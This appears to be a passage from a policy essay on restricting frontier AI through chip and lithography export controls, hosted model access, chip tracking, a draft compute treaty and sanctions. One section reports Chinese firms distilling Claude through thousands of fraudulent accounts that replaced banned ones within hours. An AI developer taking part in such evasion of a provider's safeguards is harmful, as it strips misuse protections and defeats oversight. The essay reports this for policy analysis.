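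Restricting sales of DUV machines would affect firms outside the chip industry, because these machines have much wider civilian uses than EUV machines. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are common in cars and household electronics. If it couldn't buy more DUV machines, it couldn't expand that production, and carmakers in the sanctioning countries would pay more for their chips too. Older kinds of memory would also become scarcer.

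The fifth step of the argument predicts this kind of widening, and a workaround helped to cause it. But the bill's backers want to hold back a rival's whole advanced chip industry, not just stop frontier training, and they also have commercial reasons. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that American rules are stricter than those of close allies and put American companies last. Domestic politics also widened CoCom's controls.

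The allies are resisting the bill. When the EUV ban began, ASML had no EUV sales in China to lose, but it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. In November, the Dutch foreign minister said on a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on preventing the bill's passage, and the trade minister said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML is based. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill. The allies also risk Chinese retaliation, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) notes.

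Congress seems likely to pass the measure anyway. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. In the negotiations, legislators softened the rule on servicing so that toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines, instead of being banned outright from doing so. If officials grant that permission for factories that make car chips, the existing supply of those chips can continue.

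A government that wants only to stop frontier AI could leave most DUV machines unrestricted and accept that China will make some inferior AI chips. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many chips a frontier project needs and how much longer China's chips remain inferior.

### Can China replace ASML?

China is trying to build its own EUV machine, and Reuters found that it had got further than most outsiders thought. In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype that fills nearly a whole factory floor. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip by that December, when Reuters reported on it. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

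The project supports the Bucy report's concern about know-how. The Netherlands never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, but some of the people who knew how to build one moved there. Recruiters sought recently retired engineers born in China and offered them signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Some recruits worked under false names. European privacy laws make it hard for ASML to track former employees. An $845 million court judgment against one engineer accused of stealing trade secrets achieved little because he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing. Intermediaries also bought parts of old ASML machines on the second-hand market. Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff.

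The latest evidence suggests that the remaining work will take years. In autumn 2026, a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, made mostly from Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with an early series of ASML machines whose sources produced 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for mass production. The real gap is probably larger, since Langdao appears to have measured the light where the plasma emits it, before any losses in the mirrors. The company did not switch the source on at the exhibition. It expects to bring the source to market in three to five years, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

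Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspect that the announcements of progress are meant partly to persuade Western governments that export controls are pointless and partly to attract funding. Huawei's Richard Yu has acknowledged that China still relies on DUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei is trying to compensate with shorter wiring inside its chips and faster links between them.

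Chinese firms are closer to replacing the older machines. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) reported that by July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print the finest lines of any DUV tool, for limited commercial use. These machines may not be entirely home-grown. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese model contains Zeiss lenses of a kind Zeiss sells only to ASML. That would leave suppliers with another chokepoint, at least until Chinese lens makers catch up.

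Flynn's claim that equipment controls cause little substitution now looks too optimistic. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. ASML's chief financial officer argues that the MATCH Act would speed up this shift. He has sales to protect, but the trend supports his argument. An industry veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times article warns that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, their owners might hand them to a Chinese competitor, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

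EUV lithography remains much harder to copy than the rest. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China should need less time because it can study a working design, but even ten years from 2025 would take it to 2035.

### How long denial takes

Suppose a coalition withholds both chips and chipmaking tools from the hypothetical country that has 2 million H100s. If a fifth of the remaining chips go out of service each year, the country will, as before, have too few for the frontier run in nearly 12 years. That figure comes from solving

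2,000,000 × 0.8ᵗ = 145,000

for t, the number of years. After five years, the country would still have about 655,000 chips. If its government reserved 145,000 for the frontier project, everyone else would have 72% fewer than at the start, and the project would have lost nothing. A Chinese EUV machine could well be in production before the 12 years were up.

Even a small chip industry would keep a country's stock from falling below 145,000 H100s. If a fifth of them retire each year, the country has to replace 29,000 a year, or 58,000 if its own chips are half as fast. If 40% of the 60 chips on each wafer worked, a DUV factory could make that many from about 2,400 wafers a year, or 200 a month. Large factories process tens of thousands a month. The project would also need high-bandwidth memory, which might be harder to get than the processors. Low yields make it very expensive to supply a whole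 economy with AI chips, but they are a minor obstacle for a government that wants enough for one cluster.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem for the coalition, because they let the country train a model as good as today's best even as it loses chips. The next table again assumes that the country makes no chips. An improvement of 10% means that the same amount of computing does 10% more useful training each year than the year before.

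| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until the 2 million chips are too few |
|---|---|
| None | 12 years |
| 10% | 21 years |
| 20% | 64 years |
| 25% or more | Never |

If methods improve by 25% a year, the project's needs shrink as fast as its stock of chips. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement. After two years at that rate, the model that once took 145,000 chips would take about 16,000, and the country would still have 1.28 million. A state cut off from foreign research might improve its methods more slowly, but only an extreme slowdown would bring the rate below 25%.

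The prospects are much better for a coalition that only wants to keep the country behind the frontier. If the computing in the largest training runs elsewhere grows fivefold a year, the country falls behind when

2,000,000 × 0.8ᵗ = 145,000 × 5ᵗ

Here t ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months. Even if none of the country's chips went out of service, it would fall behind in about 20 months. By then the largest runs would use roughly ten times as much computing as today's, and the country could not match them even if it gave the project every chip it had. Its small DUV factory would not help, because the factory would have to expand fivefold every year to keep the gap from growing. Better algorithms don't close the gap if both sides have them, and if the leaders keep theirs secret, the country falls further behind.

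These two results suit different goals. The US has mostly used chip policy to preserve its lead over China, and a lithography ban serves that goal well because the target falls further behind while civilian users keep whatever chips their suppliers will still sell them. A treaty against superintelligence has to prevent anyone from ever reaching a certain level of ability. Its members would also stop their own frontier training, so the sanctioned country would no longer fall further behind, and only the slow calculation would apply.

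The number of chips a holdout already has when sanctions begin matters most for such a treaty. A lithography ban can lower that number only if it starts years earlier, before anyone knows which states will refuse to sign.

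## Can civilian users be supplied while frontier development is cut off?

A lithography ban affects a country's hospitals as well as its frontier project, because both use the same chips. But governments can sometimes separate civilian uses from those they want to restrict, even when both depend on the same technology. Nuclear suppliers have done this by selling reactor fuel to countries without enrichment plants. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing. It now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors that run on imported fuel.

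A fuel supplier doesn't need to watch the reactor closely. Fresh fuel is useless for a bomb without further enrichment, and inspectors can count the fuel assemblies going in and coming out. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so Russia agreed to take back what Iran's Bushehr reactor used. But the offer of fuel doesn't always persuade a state to give up enrichment. Iran, for example, accepted the Russian fuel and kept enriching uranium.

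The AI counterpart of reactor fuel would be a product that a bank can use but a frontier developer can't use to train models. A coalition could keep the chips and sell only the answers from models running on them, or it could sell chips that it can monitor or limit.

### Answers instead of chips

Under the simplest arrangement, companies in the coalition run finished models in their own data centres and sell access to users in the target country. A hospital there sends a question over the internet and gets a reply without controlling any chips. The provider decides what the chips run, so it doesn't have to tell training from other work. It still needs to know who its customers are and watch for suspicious patterns in their requests.

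Companies already sell AI as a hosted service around the world. Most German workplaces that used generative AI relied on generally available tools, so they could probably manage with a hosted service.

Some civilian users would still lose out. A weather service needs chips for its own forecasting software. A bank may be legally barred from sending customer records abroad, and a factory may need its AI to keep working when the connection fails. Firms could train models on their own data only if the provider offered this as a supervised service.

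A hosted service also makes its users heavily dependent on the supplier. Many nuclear reactors run for 12 to 24 months between refuellings, so a country that loses its fuel supplier has time to find another, but a provider can cut off a hosted service within a minute. The equivalent of a nuclear fuel bank would be a guarantee that other providers would take over, but that would reassure nobody if those providers all answered to the same government. A treaty led by both the United States and China might at least give users a choice between rivals.

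Freely available models offer some protection too, because a firm that has downloaded one and owns a few chips can keep using it after a foreign provider closes its account. They also make the hosted service less valuable, so the coalition gains less leverage by offering it.

### Copying a hosted model

A model's answers can help train another model, whereas a reactor's electricity doesn't help anyone enrich uranium. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the replies. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that three American developers disclosed large efforts of this kind in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. One network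 ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours.

These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals, though OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much a copier gains. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the training data in the earlier example of a frontier model. That is far too little to replace the original training, but a developer could use those tokens to improve an existing 500-billion-parameter model, perhaps one that anyone can download. Training on them once would take about 10²³ operations, or less than four days on 758 H100s.

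Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. This makes it a serious problem for the US policy of preserving a lead over China, but less of a problem for a treaty against superintelligence, as long as the coalition hosts only models that it would tolerate a holdout having. Even then, a copy may lack the original's safeguards against misuse, such as refusing to help with weapons.

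Just Security argues that technical defences will not deter copying while the copiers face no real penalty, and proposes sanctions that escalate in stages. The threat of more sanctions would be weaker against a holdout already under heavy ones.

The holdout's engineers could also use the hosted model to write training software or plan experiments. To stop them, the provider would have to inspect requests and guess their purpose. Code for training a fraud filter can look much like code for a small experiment in frontier AI.

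### Chips for states that accept oversight

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state whose rules on frontier AI had not satisfied an international agency. The model is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on international safeguards. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips would be restricted. A state that later complied could start buying them again.

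The agency and its members would need to know where the chips were and who held them. Belfield would begin by giving each chip an identity number and recording every transfer in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Each holder would be responsible for a chip until it passed the chip on, and auditors would make random visits.

An auditor could look for unreported training by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, but the auditor can't tell from this test what the chip is computing.

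Random checks are much better at catching large runs than small ones. Suppose a project secretly uses 145,000 of a country's 2 million H100s, and a check exposes it whenever the auditor picks one of those chips. About 40 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only 290 chips for 100 days, so the auditor would need about 20,000 checks for the same chance of catching it.

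Approved states could still train frontier models under the agreement, because Belfield wants governments to make that training safe and secure, not ban it. A coalition that wanted to stop frontier training altogether would have to ask its members to give it up, as the United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment.

The proposal would also restrict chip sales by state rather than by user. Hospitals and banks in an approved state could buy chips, but those in a state that refused oversight would lose access along with the frontier developers, except perhaps for small orders like those the abandoned 2025 rule allowed.

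Belfield expects some states to resent this division, as many resent the one between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might object. He recognises that China might see the agreement as hostile, but answers that US controls already denied China advanced chips and offered no way to regain access. That answer is weaker since January 2026, when the US government began considering sales to China of chips such as the H200 case by case.

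Belfield also argues that states can't escape the agreement by stockpiling chips, because chips soon become uncompetitive. This is true in a race to build the best model, but uncompetitive chips can still contribute to a training run above a fixed limit.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a challenge that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Belfield estimates that moving a chip from Europe to China would add a few microseconds of delay, but the round trip would add more than 70 milliseconds, which is much easier to detect. The method could distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one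 in China, though it might not show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

Nvidia already sells Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that includes location tracking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company's tracking software estimates location partly from network delays. The customer installs a program that sends readings from its servers to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the two newest generations of chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The older generation, which includes the H100, can't do this through the tool.

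On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool so that American officials could audit where their chips were. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that it covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also inspect some chips in person after delivery but has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules or punish violations, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

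The announcement undercuts the industry's earlier doubts about chip tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Congressman Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Tracking now looks feasible when a chip's owner cooperates, but a smuggler has no reason to install the software.

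The proposed Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. That version didn't require tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let the commerce secretary waive some of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government only $12 million through 2031.

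*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text and finds it too weak. The Commerce Department could accept periodic visits instead of electronic checks, and an operator who knew when inspectors were coming could hide the evidence. The department would have a year to introduce the first requirements, and stronger ones might not apply for about four years. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to include the bill, with few changes, in the same unpassed defence package as the MATCH Act.

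Tracking places little burden on civilian users and might help some of them get chips. According to a draft of the bill submitted to the House Rules Committee in 2025, better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what.

### Limiting what a chip can do

A supplier could also sell chips that can't easily be used in a frontier training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to do this. A chip could have a cap on the operations it performs or need a renewable licence to keep working. A supplier could also lock chips into fixed sets, so that each chip exchanges data quickly only with others in its set.

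Fixed sets would be useful because running a large model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so one set of 16 could run the model, while the frontier run would need about 9,000 such sets. If the connection between two sets carried 25 gigabits a second, sending one full update of the model would take more than five minutes. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, often within seconds, so the run would become much slower.

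Developers are working on training methods that exchange updates much less often. Small sets of chips could also separately generate the answers that reinforcement learning needs. Fixed sets would therefore make frontier training harder but not impossible. They would also hurt civilian users who need many linked chips, such as weather forecasters and firms training their own large models.

None of these mechanisms is ready to be sold as a safeguard. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some aren't ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip or change how it works. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia designed it that way to avoid fears of a hidden off switch. The tool records how busy each chip is and how much data moves between chips, which could help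 an inspector recognise a training run. New limits would not affect the chips a country already has unless engineers found a way to add the limits to those chips.

If a chip needs a licence that a foreign government can refuse to renew, that government has power over every bank and hospital that uses the chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips might contain tracking or shut-off features. A state that feared sanctions would have even more reason to avoid chips that depend on a foreign licence.

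### Sixteen chips without inspection

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would restrict both clusters and training. Members would have to put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility declared to an international agency. Smaller clusters could stay outside these facilities, provided nobody combined them or used them for forbidden training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The annotations describe the draft's figures as best guesses that need further study.

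The last column of the table shows how long a cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed would take to reach each limit.

| Training in a member state | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Report to the agency first | 18 days to 5 years |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned | More than 5 years |
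| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ operations | Banned | More than 6 months |

Most ordinary users would have enough computing power under the draft's limits. At 20% of peak speed, 16 H100s could run the model with 500 billion parameters for about 28,000 people, each using 10,000 tokens a day. A firm could train a model with 7 billion parameters on nearly 240 billion tokens before it had to report anything. The agency's council could vote to exempt larger projects, and the draft's examples include medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

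A university with 300 H100s could keep using them, but only under the agency's monitoring. Inspectors might measure power use and network traffic, or require slower links between chips. They could also ask the operator to declare its workloads, then rerun some of them themselves at the agency's facility. If the results matched and the declared work accounted for all the time the chips were running, little computing would be left for a secret run.

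Checks like these have to work well, because under the draft the user bears the consequences if they fail. If the agency can't be confident that a cluster is free of forbidden work, the operator must switch it off. A hospital that had followed every rule could still lose its chips because the inspectors' methods weren't good enough.

The reporting rules would also expose secrets. Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to give the agency all its training code and supervised access to its data. A bank's data might include customers' payments. Many states would probably refuse to disclose this much, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests. Belfield points to a precedent from the 1990s, when the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

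The draft would reduce this exposure by logging access to data and inspecting sensitive sites differently. Under the draft, members would also keep AI chips apart from most other computers, so inspectors would see less unrelated work. Belfield would limit inspections to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. These precautions would protect a company's databases better than its training methods, which the agency would still see in the reported code.

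These allowances are only for members. The If Anyone Builds It draft would have members withhold AI chips and the equipment to make them from any state that stays outside. Members would also need the agency's authorisation to sell that state any other chip made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. That covers phone processors and many of the chips in cars, so the restrictions could reach much further than the US controls on China. The agency could authorise most of these sales, but that state's carmakers and phone users would depend on its decisions.

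A government can also reject monitored chips even if its companies would accept them. Of these offers, only hosted services could reach a holdout's hospitals without its government's agreement, and the government could still block the connection.

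## If sanctions do become broad, do they deter more or less?

Sanctions on AI would spread through the target's economy. This counts as a defect in the argument, but it may be an advantage against a holdout that refuses monitored chips and hosted models. A state whose banks, hospitals and factories run on imported computing has more to lose than one whose enrichment plant serves a single industry. The integration that prevents targeted sanctions could therefore strengthen coercion, and the threat of sanctions alone might deter some states from starting a frontier project.

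In a simple model of deterrence, a government gives up its project if

p × L > G

where L is the loss it would suffer from sanctions, p is the probability that the coalition imposes them, and G is what the project is worth to it. Integration raises L, but it can also lower p, because broad sanctions cost the sanctioning states more.

Suppose narrow sanctions would cost a state $20 billion and broad ones $200 billion. If the state thinks the narrow threat is 80% likely to be carried out and the broad one 5%, the expected losses are $16 billion and $10 billion. The broad threat then deters less, although the sanctions would do ten times the damage. It deters more only if the state thinks its probability is above 8%.

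### How often sanctions have worked

The UN Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, has studied the sanctions the Security Council has imposed since 1991. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* explains that the group divided each country's case into episodes because the Council often changes its measures and aims. The database then held 56 episodes, with more than 280 variables for each. The researchers judged separately whether sanctions coerced the target, constrained it (which is close to denial) or signalled support for an international norm.

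Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that these sanctions succeeded in coercing only 10% of the time, but in constraining or signalling 27% of the time. This favours denial over coercion, but all the sanctions were targeted, so we can't tell from these figures whether broader ones would have coerced better. The cases are also very unlike a frontier AI programme. Eckert, another member of the consortium, writes that 59% of the episodes concerned armed conflict. The response of a militia leader who expects to die if he gives in is poor evidence of how a finance ministry would respond to losing its cloud services.

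The Peterson Institute for International Economics keeps a larger data set of almost 200 cases, including embargoes on whole economies. Sanctions succeeded in about one in three. Biersteker and van Bergeijk calculate that they succeeded in almost half of the cases where trade between the two sides exceeded 10% of the target's GDP in the year before the sanctions. This is the best statistical support for the idea that dependence makes a state easier to coerce, but it is only a correlation, and countries that trade this much with each other may also have diplomatic reasons to settle a dispute. The gap between this data set's 33% success rate and the smaller data set's 10% does not measure the benefit of breadth, because the two cover different cases.

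Even when a target gives way, sceptics question whether sanctions were the cause. Adam Roberts of Oxford, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *The UN has more sanctions in place than ever* (2016), sees very few definite successes, except sometimes in combination with other factors. Biersteker and van Bergeijk agree that sanctions rarely operate alone, since governments also negotiate, threaten force or run covert operations. If a state stopped its AI training runs under both an embargo and the threat of an air strike, it would be unclear whether the embargo was the cause.

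Timing is a particular problem with AI. About 40% of the sanctions that changed a target's behaviour did so in their first year, while about 60% of those that failed lasted more than three years. A government with enough chips could finish a 100-day frontier training run before the economic damage built up. Deterring the run would be better than sanctioning the state afterwards.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

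Neither data set reveals much about deterrence, because a threat that works leaves no sanctions to count. If 100 governments considered a frontier project after a treaty came into force, the threat of sanctions might dissuade 80 of them, and sanctions might then persuade two of the remaining 20 to stop. A data set of imposed sanctions would record a success rate of 10%, although the policy had stopped 82 of the 100 projects. The 20 governments that went ahead would also be the hardest to persuade, because they valued their projects most or were least convinced by the threat.

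The success rate would also be 10% if the 80 had never wanted a project and the threat had made no difference, so a low rate can't show that threats work either. Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that threats are more effective than sanctions in force. Their examples include Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, who stepped down in 2012, and South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir, who signed a peace agreement in 2015. The threat of sanctions reportedly influenced both decisions, though neither involved giving up a technology.

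Sanctions hurt most when they come as a surprise, because a government that expects them can stockpile goods and find other suppliers. A treaty has to announce its penalties for them to deter anyone, but the announcement may lead a future holdout to buy as many chips as possible first. Rented computing, however, can't be stockpiled, so a state that depends on foreign data centres stays exposed to the threat even after years of warning.

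Deterrence also depends on G. A government that wants frontier AI for economic growth has good reason to fear sanctions that would shrink its economy. But if it expects superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage over every rival, it might accept almost any economic loss, especially if it thinks the sanctions would collapse once it succeeded. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets with a strong ideological commitment are almost impossible to coerce.

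### Whose loss is it?

The model treats the state as one person who both suffers the loss and makes the decision, but in an authoritarian state these are often different people. Rulers can shift the losses to their opponents, as happened in Iraq, and profit from a black market in the banned goods. AI chips would suit both purposes because they are small, valuable and easy for officials to allocate. If the government also gave its frontier project first claim on the remaining chips, other users could suffer a great deal without putting much pressure on the project.

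The public may also direct its anger at the sanctioning states. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe how governments that control the media present sanctions as an attack on the whole nation, which can strengthen support for the regime. That claim would be easy to believe if sanctions disabled the software a hospital uses to read scans.

Nobody has yet measured how losing access to AI affects a population. While adoption remains shallow, the effects would not resemble Iraq's food crisis, but an embargo that also covered oil, banking and industrial goods could cause the kinds of hardship seen under past embargoes. The usual remedy is to exempt food and medicine. Exempting medical computing would require someone to check that chips supplied to hospitals stayed there. So even sanctions meant to coerce need a boundary between civilian and forbidden uses if they are to spare civilians.

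### What it costs the sanctioning states

Even controls on named buyers can be expensive for the country that imposes them. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions from three US lists of restricted or unverified foreign buyers. They used a database of business relationships to find these buyers' American suppliers, then compared those suppliers with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry.

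When the government listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell 2.5% relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion. These firms' revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks tightened the terms of their loans. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. They also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, probably for fear that those customers would resell to listed ones. The listed firms found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from other countries.

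The $130 billion reflects the future losses investors expected the firms to suffer, not actual lost sales. The loss may be smaller for AI chips as long as they are scarce enough that the maker can sell them to someone else. The study contrasts these controls with ordinary sanctions, which often fall on small countries. It cites research on German firms that found little collateral damage from such sanctions.

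Companies can also break one country's law by obeying another's. On 30 November 2026, the US government warned American firms in China that they risked penalties there for complying with US sanctions and export controls, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. China's Commerce Ministry called the warning a smear.

Broad sanctions can also harm allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November 2026 chip rule excludes Israeli designers of advanced chips from one of its categories of trusted firms. Those without prior approval face immediate disruption. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that BIS may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. Such pressure can keep a reluctant partner compliant, but it also gives that partner a reason to stop cooperating.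 In the 1990s, Libya responded to UN sanctions by rallying African and Arab governments against them.

### China hits back

China has retaliated against US chip controls by restricting materials and parts that other countries' factories need. In December 2024, it responded to wider controls under President Biden by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three go into semiconductors or military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

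Retaliation, like sanctions, can spread into the civilian economy. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, which are used in magnets, hard disks and chipmaking. On 9 October it added five more and claimed the power to license some goods made abroad if controlled Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a Chinese spokesman linked the measures to a US rule, issued ten days earlier, on subsidiaries of listed companies, and that the measures covered a wide range of commercial goods without regard to military use.

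A separate dispute that autumn involved Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes about 100 billion simple chips a year. Most cost a cent or two and do jobs like controlling car windows. On 30 September, the Dutch government restricted the company's decisions because it feared the owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production to China. Four days later, China banned exports of Nexperia products from the country, where the company packages about 70% of its chips, according to Industriemagazin's *Nexperia-Konflikt*.

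Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Világgazdaság's *Képtelen visszaállni a termelésre a magyarok egyik kedvenc autómárkája* (2026) reports that Honda halved production at its Canadian plant and stopped it at one in Mexico. Industriemagazin's *Nexperia-Krise* puts Honda's lost output for 2025 at 110,000 vehicles. According to VietTimes' *Honda tạm dừng hoạt động nhiều nhà máy do khủng hoảng* (2026), Honda estimated that the chip shortage in North America could cost it up to 150 billion yen (about $958 million) in operating profit. Nexperia's total sales are only about $2 billion a year. The value of trade can therefore badly understate how much a buyer depends on it, so a country's spending on chips may be a poor measure of its dependence on AI.

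Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. The following month, China suspended its October rare-earth rules and its ban on the three minerals for about a year. The Dutch government suspended its order, and China eased the Nexperia export ban. According to The Straits Times, China's controls helped pressure Washington to back down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. If so, the threat of retaliation deterred the sanctioning state for about a year.

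Governments can lift an export ban in a day, but restoring a supply chain takes longer. Nexperia, for example, is still divided. In February 2026, a Dutch court kept Wingtech from controlling the company during an investigation that could last until August 2029. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) reports that a Chinese court has since frozen more than €270 million of Nexperia's assets.

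The US rule of 16 November 2026 against renting chips to Chinese companies strained the bargain. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi still welcomed Trump to Shenzhen that week. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to American military users and the general licensing rules stayed in force, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

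Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that on 4 December China's foreign ministry was still objecting in words, warning of a "technological iron curtain". Retaliation would also hurt China. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks new rare-earth controls would wreck the truce when Beijing badly wants to prevent further chip restrictions. China may also be waiting, since the two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December and the tariff truce expires on 10 January. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are adapting. Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

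### Would the coalition carry out the threat?

These costs give a target reason to doubt that the coalition would impose broad sanctions. But the coalition could start with chips, then add cloud providers, banks and industrial goods as the target found ways around each measure. This gradual widening, which the argument treats as a failure, could make the threat more believable, because no government would have to approve the full cost at once. A state that had watched the sanctions on Iran grow might take even a small first step seriously.

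The same drift makes it harder to believe that the sanctions would end. A government has little reason to stop its training runs if it expects the coalition to keep the sanctions for some other purpose. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, and the United States restored its sanctions three years later. To coerce a target, a coalition would have to specify in advance what the target must do and which measures it would then lift. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets comply more readily with narrow demands, such as "shut down this cluster and admit inspectors", than with vague ones, such as "stop threatening our technological lead", which a target could never be sure it had met.

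### A small renter and a large manufacturer

A small state that rents 20,000 H100s in foreign data centres at $2 an hour each pays about $350 million a year. The providers would lose at most that much a year by cutting it off, and less while chips are scarce, because they could soon rent the H100s to someone else. If the state makes nothing that the coalition needs, it can't retaliate much. A threat to cut off all its computing and some of its other trade is therefore quite believable.

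The coalition would rarely need such a threat, because it can close the frontier project's account and leave the hospitals' accounts open. Even with all 20,000 chips, the project would need two years for the frontier run in the earlier example, and the provider could interrupt the run at any time.

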